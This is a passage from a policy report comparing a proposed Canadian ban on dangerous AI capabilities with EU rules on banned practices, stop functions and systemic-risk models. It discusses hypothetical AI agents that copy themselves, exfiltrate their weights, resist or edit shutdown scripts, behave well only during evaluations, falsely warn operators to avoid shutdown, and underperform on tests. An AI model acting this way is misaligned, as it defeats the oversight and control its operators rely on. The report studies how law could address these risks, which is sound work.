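The definition has four parts: the list of abilities, the compute threshold, an optional reference to uses that the EU bans, and "other criteria" that regulations may add. The French text puts neither "and" nor "or" between them. The list of abilities, which follows the words "is able to do the following", has no "and" or "or" either. Read literally, the ban would apply only to a system that had every ability on the list, including designing weapons of mass destruction, directing lethal weapons and copying itself, and that also exceeded the compute threshold.

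Tessari L'Allié almost certainly meant that meeting any one criterion would be enough. His one-page summary illustrates the tier with systems able to design weapons of mass destruction and doesn't mention compute. Unpredictability would also be an odd reason for the compute criterion if a prosecutor still had to prove a dangerous ability. The English version of his second brief describes single capabilities, such as active deception, as high or unacceptable risks regardless of use.

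The power to add criteria by regulation also suggests that a system has to meet only one criterion to be banned. Tessari L'Allié wanted the core definitions in the Act so that regulators could not make them meaningless, and he wanted regulations only to add to them. Each added criterion bans more systems if meeting one is enough. If a system had to meet them all, a regulator hostile to the ban could make it ineffective by adding a few, which is what he was trying to prevent.

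A defence lawyer could still point out that the brief's definition of single-purpose systems has an "or" after its first criterion, so a court could treat the omission of "or" elsewhere as deliberate. Canadian courts also resolve real ambiguities in criminal law in favour of the accused.

A compromise reading would ban a system only if it has at least one listed ability and exceeds the compute limit. The readings give very different results for actual models. Anthropic's figure of 10^26 operations is an upper bound, and the brief's limit is a tenth of that. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses for each token) and were trained on about 60 tokens per active parameter. At six operations per parameter per token, training would have taken about 7 × 10^25 operations, or seven times the limit.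 The last two systems in this table are invented.

| System | Training operations | Any one criterion | One ability plus compute | Every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About 1.6 × 10^25 | Ban | Ban if it has a listed ability | No ban |
| Claude Opus 4 series, on Nesov's guess | About 7 × 10^25 | Ban | Ban if it has a listed ability | No ban |
| Small agent that copies itself unprompted | 5 × 10^24 | Ban | No ban | No ban |
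| Weather model with no listed ability | 2 × 10^25 | Ban | No ban | No ban |

If meeting any one criterion is enough, the ban covers the weather model, which nobody considers dangerous, and probably most of the leading chatbots since 2023. The compromise reading excludes the weather model, but it also excludes the small agent, which is the kind of system the copying clause is about. The ban would also have weakened quickly under this reading. If the computation needed to match a given model fell sixfold each year, a developer could match a model trained with 1.6 × 10^25 operations using fewer than 10^25 after about three months. If a system must meet every criterion, the ban covers nothing, at least until regulations supply the "other criteria".

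### A moratorium on possession

The brief would forbid anyone to possess an unacceptable-risk system or try to possess one. The Canadian company described in the previous section, whose unreleased agent copies itself during a test, would have had no duties under the minister's amendments. Under the brief, it would be breaking the law for as long as it kept the weights, and even the training run might count as an attempt to possess the system. Tessari L'Allié did not specify a mental element or a grace period. A company that found the ability through careful testing would apparently have to delete its model at once or risk prosecution, while one that never tested for it would face less legal risk.

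A ban on possession alone might still let Canadians use a chatbot through a website, because they would not hold its weights, which may be in an American data centre. The ban would apply to laboratories in Canada, to anyone who downloads a banned model, and perhaps to a cloud company that stores the weights for a customer.

A new Canadian AI safety and ethics commission, modelled on the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, could lift the moratorium for individual systems. It would have at least 50 staff and the power to issue orders and make regulations. It could allow a system only if the system's safety and benefit to the public had been established "beyond a reasonable doubt".

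Criminal courts apply that standard to the prosecution to protect the accused. Here the burden would fall on whoever wants the system, and it would be extremely heavy. To show with 95% confidence that a system copies itself unprompted in at most one in a million trials, a developer would need about three million trials in which it never did so.

One company's experience suggests that no leading developer could meet the standard today. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who led Anthropic's alignment evaluation team in 2023 and 2024, told MPs in March 2026 that the company had intended never to release a model it couldn't prove safe (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence*, 2026). He said it removed that provision after finding that it could not prove its models either safe or dangerous. Tessari L'Allié might reply that this is a good reason for a moratorium.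 But a temporary ban with a standard nobody can meet would last indefinitely unless the science improves.

The proposal also makes the evidence hard to collect, because a developer cannot run three million trials on a system it is not allowed to possess. The brief includes no research licence for unacceptable-risk systems, and it would explicitly extend the moratorium to the government, national security agencies and their contractors. Government scientists who wanted to test whether a foreign model could replicate itself would need the commission's permission to hold a copy, and the commission could give that permission only after somebody had proved the model safe. An exemption for tests in sealed facilities would solve this problem.

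For penalties, Tessari L'Allié turned to the Act's general offences, which allowed prison terms. He argued that punishing only people who knowingly made a system available and caused harm was dangerously vague and in effect encouraged private development. He doubted that fines would deter anyone when billions of dollars were at stake for whoever came first.

In an ordinary prosecution, the Crown would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the system belonged in the tier. An ability such as unprompted self-replication is difficult to prove, for the same reasons that its absence is. Training compute is easier to prove, using chip records and electricity bills. If the 10^25 compute threshold counted as a separate criterion, prosecutors would probably rely on it in most cases, and the list of abilities would matter much less.

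The brief would have helped them by making chip designers, data-centre owners and cloud providers report their capacity and check their customers' identities. But large training runs no longer stand out as they did in 2023. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single site could complete more than 20 runs of that size in a month.

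### Why research and open-source work are included

Tessari L'Allié gave two reasons for regulating research. First, developers cannot reliably predict what a general-purpose model will be able to do, and he thought some of the worst behaviours, including self-modification and resistance to shutdown, could appear during pre-training, long before release. Second, once pre-training is over, the model is a file that people can steal or share.

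The argument about theft is the stronger of the two. A model in pre-training mostly predicts text and has no tools to resist shutdown, so resistance seems more likely to appear later, when developers train the model to act as an agent. Even so, that training usually happens before release. Jérémie Harris, another witness before the committee, similarly warned that models become targets for theft as soon as development begins, and that accidents and loss of control become more likely as their capabilities grow (transcript on openparliament.ca).

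The Canadian Bar Association, by contrast, called the Act's scheme "burdensome and documentation-intense" and proposed exempting pure research, according to National Magazine's *Making AI legislation work for Canadians*. The exemption would have applied only to research without public deployment and "without a real risk of harm". Work on a self-replicating agent might well fail the second condition, so the association and Tessari L'Allié may have disagreed less about such agents than about everyday research on large models.

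The brief points to two gaps in the Act's coverage of open-source models. The Act regulated interprovincial and international trade, so it might not cover a model that was given away. The government had also explained that distributing a model alone would carry no obligations, because a model is not a complete AI system. Tessari L'Allié compared this to a law on computers that exempts any computer without a screen and keyboard. He added that publishing weights gives everyone, including malicious and reckless people, the results of an enormous amount of training.

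A ban that extends beyond trade needs a different constitutional basis. The 2023 proposal argued that advanced AI is a federal matter because it did not exist at Confederation and the provinces cannot deal with it separately. This resembles the test Canadian courts apply to matters of national concern, though they have accepted few subjects under it.

### The second brief

By early 2024 the group was asking for less. Tessari L'Allié told the committee on 29 January that Canada needed the Act partly for "banning or regulating high risk use cases and capabilities" (AIGS Canada, *“Canada's on us” L'Allié delivers moving oral testimony on Bill C-27*). A month later, in *Feedback on the Minister's amendments and updated recommendations* (2024), he called the minister's updatable schedule "a very elegant solution", better than the fixed tiers in his first brief.

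He listed five remaining changes and put capabilities first. The schedule of high-impact systems covered only uses, and he wanted it to also cover abilities such as unprompted self-modification and active deception. These abilities could appear in both general-purpose and single-purpose systems, and in research before a system has any clear use. This small edit would have let cabinet list an ability such as shutdown resistance, which it otherwise could not do.

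It would also have replaced the ban with regulation, since the developer of a high-impact system could continue as long as it met its duties. The five changes do not include the moratorium, the 10^25 threshold or proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The ban survives only in a recommendation on open-source development, which he considered too hard to regulate in detail. He suggested strengthening the Act's general offences to "simply ban the worst offences", but did not list them in that recommendation. The brief linked to a full text of the bill with the group's proposed wording.

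He still wanted the Act to cover research. The minister's amendments limited it to systems on the market or in use, which he called a key weakness of the EU's law that Canada should not copy. He also welcomed the regulator's power to order a system to cease operations, which he thought would probably be more effective than fines. He retreated on bans partly because the bill was late in its review and he wanted changes that were "simple and achievable".

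### The group's position since the bill died

In October 2025 the group published *Preparing for the AI Crisis*, a white paper that barely mentions a ban. In it, Tessari L'Allié (2025) asked the federal government for four actions by the third quarter of 2026: a task force under the prime minister, global talks, national resilience and a public conversation about AI. The phrase "ban unacceptable capabilities" appears under resilience, where it shares a line with labels for AI content, and again under economic policy. The paper does not define these capabilities.

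The emphasis changed because the paper's main argument is that a country that pauses alone is still exposed to what other countries develop, and that Canada's only real option is therefore a global agreement. The 2023 brief also conceded that no country can protect its citizens alone, but it treated a domestic ban as the best way to deter dangerous development within Canada.

The ban became more prominent again in March 2026, when Tessari L'Allié returned to the industry committee. His list of unacceptable abilities now included evading monitoring and spawning other systems, neither of which has a clause of its own in the 2023 brief, and left out weapons and active deception. Every item on the list now applied only when a system acts without its users' instruction or authorization, so the ban would not cover the dental practice's assistant, which installed itself on request.

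In his view, the newest AI agents already met the description, and he asked for "an immediate moratorium on the latest generation of AI agents". He told MPs that agents often launch other agents without being told to because it works better, so the item on spawning would cover much ordinary coding software. At the same hearing, he said that systems that people could permanently lose control of probably did not exist yet. Giuliani (2026) reported that the committee held the last meeting of its study on 16 June and expected to publish its findings after the House returned in the fall.

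## The European Union's list of banned AI practices

The EU's AI Act has an unacceptable-risk tier like the one the 2023 Canadian brief proposed, but it bans practices rather than abilities. The Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its Article 5 lists the AI practices banned in the EU. The most detailed reading of that list is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025). The guidelines from the Commission, the EU's executive, do not bind the Court of Justice, which makes the final decision on what the Act means.

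### The eight original bans

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned eight practices:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that distort their behaviour and cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation to the same effect;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life;
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
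- building facial-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sorting people by biometric data to infer such things as their race, politics, religion or sex life;
- live biometric identification by the police in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person.

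Six of these eight practices involve scoring, watching or sorting people. A system's abilities matter little to whether a practice is banned. Under the ban on inferring emotions, for example, a company may sell a general-purpose system that can recognise emotions, but an employer who uses it to infer employees' emotions breaks the law, even if the seller's terms already forbade this. According to the guidelines, the seller may not know where customers will use the feature, but should act if it learns of misuse.

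Violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or, for companies with a worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, up to 7 per cent of that turnover. The rules for enforcing the bans began to apply on 2 August 2026, a year and a half after the bans did. The European Commission recommends reading Article 5 narrowly because violations of the bans interfere the most with other people's freedoms and lead to the highest fines. This counts against extending the article to cover loss of control.

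### The elements of the manipulation ban

The ban on manipulation comes closest to the behaviours in the Canadian brief, because it covers deception. According to the guidelines, it applies only if four conditions hold at once:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
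4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm.

Deception can count under the ban even if nobody intended it. The guidelines note that a system may learn to deceive simply because doing so improves its performance at the task its developers trained it for. A chatbot that makes up facts by accident usually doesn't count, as long as its maker has warned users, added safeguards and kept it out of sensitive fields such as health.

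The guidelines draw on consumer law to assess the effect on behaviour. An authority asks how an average member of the affected group would respond, and does not have to prove that anyone's decision has already changed. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, but it must be significant, which bruises normally are not. Significance depends on the harm's severity and scale, how vulnerable the victims are and whether the harm can be undone.

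In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot that its maker meant to encourage healthy habits urges some users to exercise hard without resting or drinking water. These users can be expected to follow the advice and risk a heart attack. The Commission concludes that the "mere fact" that the chatbot can distort behaviour so harmfully is enough for a ban, if its maker has not taken appropriate preventive measures.

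This ban covers the ability only because it is likely to hurt users and nobody has guarded against it, although the ban sounds like a capability threshold. The maker can stay within the law by adding safeguards. Under the brief's clause on active deception, safeguards are not enough, and an individual developer needs the regulator's permission. The poker program that the clause might ban would presumably be legal in the EU, since its opponents know that players bluff.

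### Hiding, copying and refusing to stop

None of the bans mentions self-replication or shutdown. The European Commission's guidelines do mention evading monitoring, as an example of a deceptive technique. In the example, a system learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, suspends its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. The Commission calls this particularly dangerous because it "defies any external human oversight", and says the ban on deceptive techniques may apply if significant harm is reasonably likely.

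The guidelines do not explain how this example meets the conditions of the ban. Presumably the person deceived is the evaluator, who approves a release they would otherwise have refused, and the released system then harms a customer. A developer could object that the harm came from the system's later behaviour, not from the evaluator's decision, but this seems weak because the customer would never have had the system without that decision. Evaluation awareness alone would not meet the conditions, since a model that recognises a test and behaves as usual has misled nobody.

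The ban fits the other behaviours poorly. An agent that copies itself to a rented server may deal only with computers, so there may be no human decision to distort. The ban could apply if the agent tricked an administrator into giving it a password, but only because of the trick and the harm that followed. An agent that edits its shutdown script doesn't distort a decision either, because its operator still decides freely and with full information to switch it off, even though the decision has no effect.

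| What the system does | Is a person deceived? | Is a decision distorted? | Under the manipulation ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves well only during tests | Yes, the evaluator | Yes, the approval | Ban if significant harm is likely |
| Turns off its activity log | Perhaps, if the gap looks innocent | Perhaps, the reviewer's | Doubtful |
| Copies itself to a rented server | No | No | No ban |
| Edits its shutdown script | No | No | No ban |
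| Falsely warns that a shutdown would destroy patient records | Yes, the operator | Yes, the shutdown | Ban if significant harm is likely |

The remaining bans don't cover self-copying itself. If a self-copying agent exploited someone's age or scraped photographs of faces, the law would apply to the exploitation or the scraping. Article 5 also applies only to AI systems, so it would not cover a model that is just a file of weights.

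### The additions of 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mostly simplifies or postpones parts of the AI Act, but it also adds two bans to Article 5. The first covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The second covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026).

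The word "capabilities" appears in the operative text of these bans. A provider, the Act's term for a company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, breaks the law in either of two cases:

- the system's intended purpose is to produce the forbidden material;
- the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or features make such output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

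Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden output or make it sufficiently unlikely. The preamble adds that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capabilities of such systems. A provider may therefore market an image generator that could draw a real person naked, but only with adequate safeguards. A business that uses the generator breaks the law only if it sets out to make the forbidden material.

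A drafter could adapt this wording to loss of control by forbidding anyone to market an agent that lacks adequate safeguards and whose capabilities make unauthorised copying foreseeable and reproducible. Developers could realistically comply with that rule, but they could hardly meet the brief's requirement to prove safety beyond a reasonable doubt.

Two features of the wording would cause problems, though. First, an agent that copies itself once in 10,000 runs may not do so reproducibly, yet one copy could be enough to cause harm. Second, the Omnibus relies partly on correcting misuse after someone reports it. A provider can block a prompt that produced an illegal image, but it may be unable to recall a copy of an agent that has already left its servers.

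Unlike the Canadian brief's moratorium, the ban on child abuse material allows for testing. Where national law recognises a defence for legitimate work, an evaluator may test a system's safeguards by trying to make it produce such material.

### Research before release

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a provider places a system on the market or puts it into service. The European Commission gives the example of developers testing functions that would be illegal manipulation in a consumer product. The Act also excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research.

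The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. In the guidelines' example, a city wants to try facial recognition in the streets during carnival and recruits volunteers for the system to identify. The city must comply with the Act unless it uses one of the Act's supervised testing schemes. Testing an agent in a sealed network does fall under the exclusion. It is less clear whether a test that gives an agent a live internet connection does, because the definition of real-world testing covers only tests of a system for its intended purpose.

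If the EU added self-replication to Article 5 and the Canadian company from the earlier example moved to Europe, the company could still train its agent and watch it copy itself in the laboratory. The ban would apply once the company used the agent on its own commercial software, because putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". The Canadian amendments were less clear about internal use. Article 5 would also apply if the company gave the agent away as open-source software.

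If the agent escaped during a sealed test, the company would probably not have broken even the enlarged Article 5. Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and the company would not have supplied it to anyone. Tessari L'Allié was thinking of this kind of limit when he warned Canada against copying the EU. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which his moratorium would have covered.

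### The stop function

The Act deals with shutdown in Article 14, which covers high-risk systems, the tier below banned practices. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, and bring it safely to a halt with a stop button or similar procedure. A provider that breaches the high-risk requirements faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover, less than half the maximum for a banned practice.

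Most high-risk systems fall into one of two groups. The first covers sensitive uses in eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, including employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The second covers products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, and their safety components. Article 14 was due to apply to the first group from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed that to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for the second group, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Even after those dates, a provider already selling a system can generally keep selling the same model without a stop function until it significantly changes the design.

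The duty in Article 14 concerns what people can do to a system, whereas the brief's shutdown clause concerns whether the system can avoid being stopped. If an agent that screens job applicants could edit the script that ends its process, its provider can comply with Article 14 by moving the stop control to a separate machine that the agent cannot reach. The operator can then stop the agent, though it is as skilled as before. Under the Canadian clause, the provider would have to argue that the agent is no longer "able" to prevent a shutdown, and a tester might challenge that claim by giving the agent access to the other machine.

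If a system does defeat its stop button, the provider would probably be in breach of Article 14, because oversight that fails in use is hardly effective. The provider would then have to repair the control or withdraw the system, but it could keep the model and sell it in another product.

A stop function also depends on the operator knowing where the system is running. If an agent has started a second copy of itself on a rented server, pressing the button halts only the original. Many agents will not be required to have a stop button at all. An agent whose intended purpose is writing software falls under none of the eight areas, so Article 14 does not apply to it, however good it is at resisting shutdown.

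### How the list changes

The Commission must review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, but it can change only the high-risk list on its own authority. It does so by delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of national ministers objects. Any use it adds must fall within one of the eight areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. A new ban requires ordinary legislation, which Parliament and the Council must both adopt.

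The faster procedure therefore does little to address loss of control. The Commission could add another use of AI in critical infrastructure, and those systems would then need a stop function, but it could not add shutdown resistance, because that is not a use of AI. The 2023 Canadian amendments had the same limitation.

Legislation can be fairly quick when there is agreement. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, the European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the new bans applied less than six months later. By then, supporters could point to many victims of sexual deepfakes, whereas supporters of a ban on self-replication would have to argue from a harm that has mostly not happened yet.

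The European Commission's first yearly review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), suggests that this would be difficult. A new ban requires a practice outside the current list that undermines EU values or fundamental rights, and a gap in other EU law. The Commission looked for such practices in 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. It set aside those that presented only hypothetical risks and examined about 30 per cent of the 3,791 more closely. The only potential gap it identified in Article 5 concerned sexual deepfakes and child abuse material.

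The method is reasonable for practices that leave victims but poorly suited to self-replication. An agent that copies itself in a test has harmed nobody, so the Commission would probably class the incident as hypothetical.

Most of the member states the Commission consulted saw no need for new bans, partly because nobody had yet enforced the existing ones. In a public consultation, slightly more than 10 per cent of the 547 respondents proposed additions, although the Commission counted anyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list.

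The European Commission's report mentions no proposal to ban AI systems from replicating themselves, resisting shutdown or evading monitoring. The closest suggestion came from one member state, which wanted the Commission to consider banning AI systems intended to develop or distribute malware. The Commission replied that existing EU law, including a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, seemed to cover the risks sufficiently, and it listed the matter for further monitoring.

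That answer works less well for an agent that spreads without instructions, because laws against hacking apply to a person who meant to break in, and there may be no such person. The member state's wording would not have covered the agent either, since its maker intended it for another purpose. The Commission could also answer a proposal on loss of control by pointing to the Act's separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

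## The European Union's rules for models with systemic risk

The AI Act deals with self-copying and loss of control in its chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents. It classes the most capable of these as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Companies may build and sell them, but must test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

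### Which models belong to the class

The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A systemic risk is a risk specific to such capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

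The definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with its rivals and does not name any particular ability. If the leading models of 2028 can all copy themselves, a weaker model that can also do so might fall outside the definition because its rivals are more capable, whereas a ban on models that can copy themselves would still cover it.

Because the comparison is hard to make in advance, the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. Under Article 52, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a developer planning to train a model for coding agents with 4 × 10^25 operations would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold. The notice would probably be due before training ends, and well before anyone can test the finished model for self-replication.

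The developer can contest the presumption in its notification, but Article 52 allows this only exceptionally, if the model's specific characteristics mean that it presents no systemic risk. The argument has to rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A developer might succeed if inefficient training had produced a mediocre model, but would have a weak case if the model could complete most replication tasks. The presumption would not apply to the weather model that the 2023 Canadian brief might have banned for its training compute, because it is not a general-purpose model.

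The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use;
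- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- the number of registered end users.

Self-replication is not on the list, but a replication test evaluates a model's capabilities and autonomy. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives scaffolding as one reason a model below the threshold might pose systemic risks. A small agent that copies itself unprompted could therefore be classified as a model with systemic risk. The Commission would still have to show that the agent's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the leading models, which would be difficult if the agent did little else well.

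The compute threshold was still 10^25 floating-point operations in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, but the Commission can change it by delegated act. It can add benchmarks and indicators the same way, so it could presumably make a score on a replication test an indicator of high-impact capabilities without new legislation, as long as the change was necessary to reflect the state of the art. It cannot change the list of banned practices by delegated act.

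The Act mentions self-copying only in recital 110, part of the introductory text that explains the articles. The recital's examples of systemic risk include unintended problems of control, models that copy themselves, and models that train other models. A recital can help a court interpret an article but creates no duty of its own. Recital 110 has had its main practical effect through a code of practice, which draws on it for its list of risks.

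### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but gives few details. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies them. The Code is voluntary, but according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider that does not follow it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance".

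The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

Signatories to the Code must assess four risks, whatever their model is for: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues point out that this is broader than the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because it includes cases where people could regain control. An agent that delays its shutdown for an hour might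 therefore count as a loss of control under the Code.

The Code also lists possible sources of risk, with separate lists for capabilities, propensities and what it calls affordances, such as the tools and computing power a model can access. The six behaviours from the start of this report appear in different places in the Code.

| Behaviour | Where the Code covers it |
|---|---|
| Evading monitoring | A listed capability, and part of the definition of deception |
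| Self-replication | A listed capability, and a named source of loss of control |
| Self-exfiltration | A threat that security measures must address, and a reportable breach |
| Spawning other systems | A named source of loss of control |
| Autonomous resource acquisition | No mention by name; the propensity for "power-seeking" comes closest |
| Shutdown resistance | No listed capability, but the definition of loss of control includes it |

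Gaps in these lists matter less than they would in a criminal statute, where a missing item could lead to an acquittal, because a signatory must also look for sources of risk that aren't listed.

### Testing the model and setting the tiers

The developer in the example starts by writing scenarios in which its model could cause a loss of control. In one, a hosting company gives the model a cloud account to fix customers' websites, and the model uses the account to start copies of itself. The developer then has to test whether the model could do this.

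The Code sets fairly demanding standards for elicitation. Testers need enough time, which the Code suggests should be at least 20 business days in most cases, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They must try to prevent the model from deliberately underperforming. They must also match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and give it the tools it will have in ordinary use. For self-replication, there may be no one misusing the model, so the tools matter more. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer searched early and found nobody qualified, or the model is no riskier than one that has already passed.

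Suppose the testers set 20 replication tasks, such as renting a server, passing an identity check and starting a working copy, and the model completes 16. The Code has no pass mark. Instead, the developer defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on capabilities, though they can also take propensities into account. The developer might have chosen these:

| Tier | Replication tasks completed | Safeguards the developer would need |
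|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 30 per cent | Ordinary access controls |
| 2 | 30 to 89 per cent | Sealed test networks and monitoring of every agent with internet access |
| 3 | 90 per cent or more | No release until outside testers have tried and failed to get a copy out |

A score of 80 per cent puts the model in tier 2, but the developer must add a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that might fail. The small size of the test justifies a fairly large margin by itself, because with 16 successes in 20 tasks, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 58 to 92 per cent. A margin of ten percentage points would move the model into tier 3.

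A competitor could start its top tier at 95 per cent, use a margin of five points and leave an identical model in tier 2. Both companies would have measurable tiers and a margin. The Code requires each to justify its choices, but it does not specify how many copies of a model are too many.

### Deciding whether to go ahead

The developer must next decide whether the risk is acceptable. Signatories promise to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it is. If the risk is unacceptable, or they can foresee that it soon will be, they must take measures before proceeding. These can include holding back the model, restricting access to it, or withdrawing or recalling it if it is already on the market. They then add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

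In the example, the developer holds back the release. It trains the model to refuse requests to copy itself, blocks its access to new cloud accounts and has a second system monitor its commands. The Code treats a model that tries to escape as an insider threat. It expects signatories to run models in isolated environments and set alerts for copies of the weights on unmanaged devices. A model is exempt from the security duties if a more capable one is available for download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since thieves could download the better model instead, but an exempt model could still copy itself.

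Outside testers then try 300 times to get a copy out through the safeguards, and every attempt fails. By the usual statistical bound, the true success rate under those conditions could still be as high as 1 per cent. The developer concludes this is acceptable as long as customers use the model only through the developer's servers, and releases it. Without the safeguards, the model can still complete 16 of the 20 tasks.

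By the release date, the developer must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must justify the decision to release the model, describe the safety margin and state the conditions under which the justification would fail. It must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers bring out the model's full abilities. The developer does not have to wait for approval, but it must generally update the report at least every six months if the model remains among its most capable.

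The developer can skip the outside evaluation for its next model if that model counts as "similarly safe or safer". It can count as such if its benchmark scores are no higher than the previous model's and the developer knows of no other reason to expect more risk. These benchmarks can be lightweight, so they might miss a small change that made the model more likely to copy itself.

### Reporting an escape

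Suppose the released model later finds a flaw in its isolated environment and uploads its weights to an outside server. The Code counts self-exfiltration as a serious cybersecurity breach, and the developer has five days from learning of the model's involvement to send an initial report. The deadlines for other incidents depend on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
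- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the chain of events and the model outputs that led to the incident.

The Act defines a serious incident only by the harms in the bulleted list. Under the Code, a model copy that has not yet hurt anyone is also reportable if it involved a breach, which is important for loss of control. The Code's definition of exfiltration covers even a model that gains access to its weights in secure storage.

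A failed exfiltration attempt would be a near miss, which has no separate reporting deadline. The developer would have to consider it in later assessments, and update its report to the AI Office if the attempt undermined its case for releasing the model. If the weights were already public, a new copy on a rented server would not count as exfiltration, and the developer might have nothing to report until the copy caused damage.

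### Whether this is a conditional ban

The promise to proceed only if the risk is acceptable has the form of a conditional ban on development as well as sale. This goes further than Canada's 2023 amendments, which did not regulate most laboratory work. The Code also covers a developer's own use of its model, so a signatory must assess even a model that only its staff will use.

The EU rule is much weaker in substance than the ban in the Canadian brief. It applies to the risk that remains after safeguards, so a company can keep a model that is very good at copying itself if its safeguards reduce the risk enough. The company also makes the first decision about its own model, whereas the brief gave that decision to a public commission.

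The tiers cannot work as a list of banned abilities either, because the Code requires developers to define at least one tier that their model has not reached. If the model had completed all 20 tasks, its developer would have had to define a further tier, perhaps for models that can copy themselves while human defenders try to stop them. The Code does not require any tier at which a company must stop permanently.

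Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Following the Code is one way to show compliance, though not conclusive evidence of it, and breaking a commitment in the Code is not automatically illegal. However, a signatory that released a model after finding the risk unacceptable would have great difficulty showing that it had complied in some other way.

### The Commission's powers over models

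The Commission gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), it can demand documents and information under Article 91, evaluate a model itself under Article 92, require corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101.

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to mitigate a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk at EU level. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Unlike the Canadian minister under the 2022 bill, the Commission does not have to believe that harm is imminent, so a successful escape by the example model in the Commission's own tests might be enough to justify these measures. The Commission can also discuss the problem with the provider first and make the provider's commitments binding instead of imposing measures.

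Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Losing access to the EU market would probably cost a large developer more than that.

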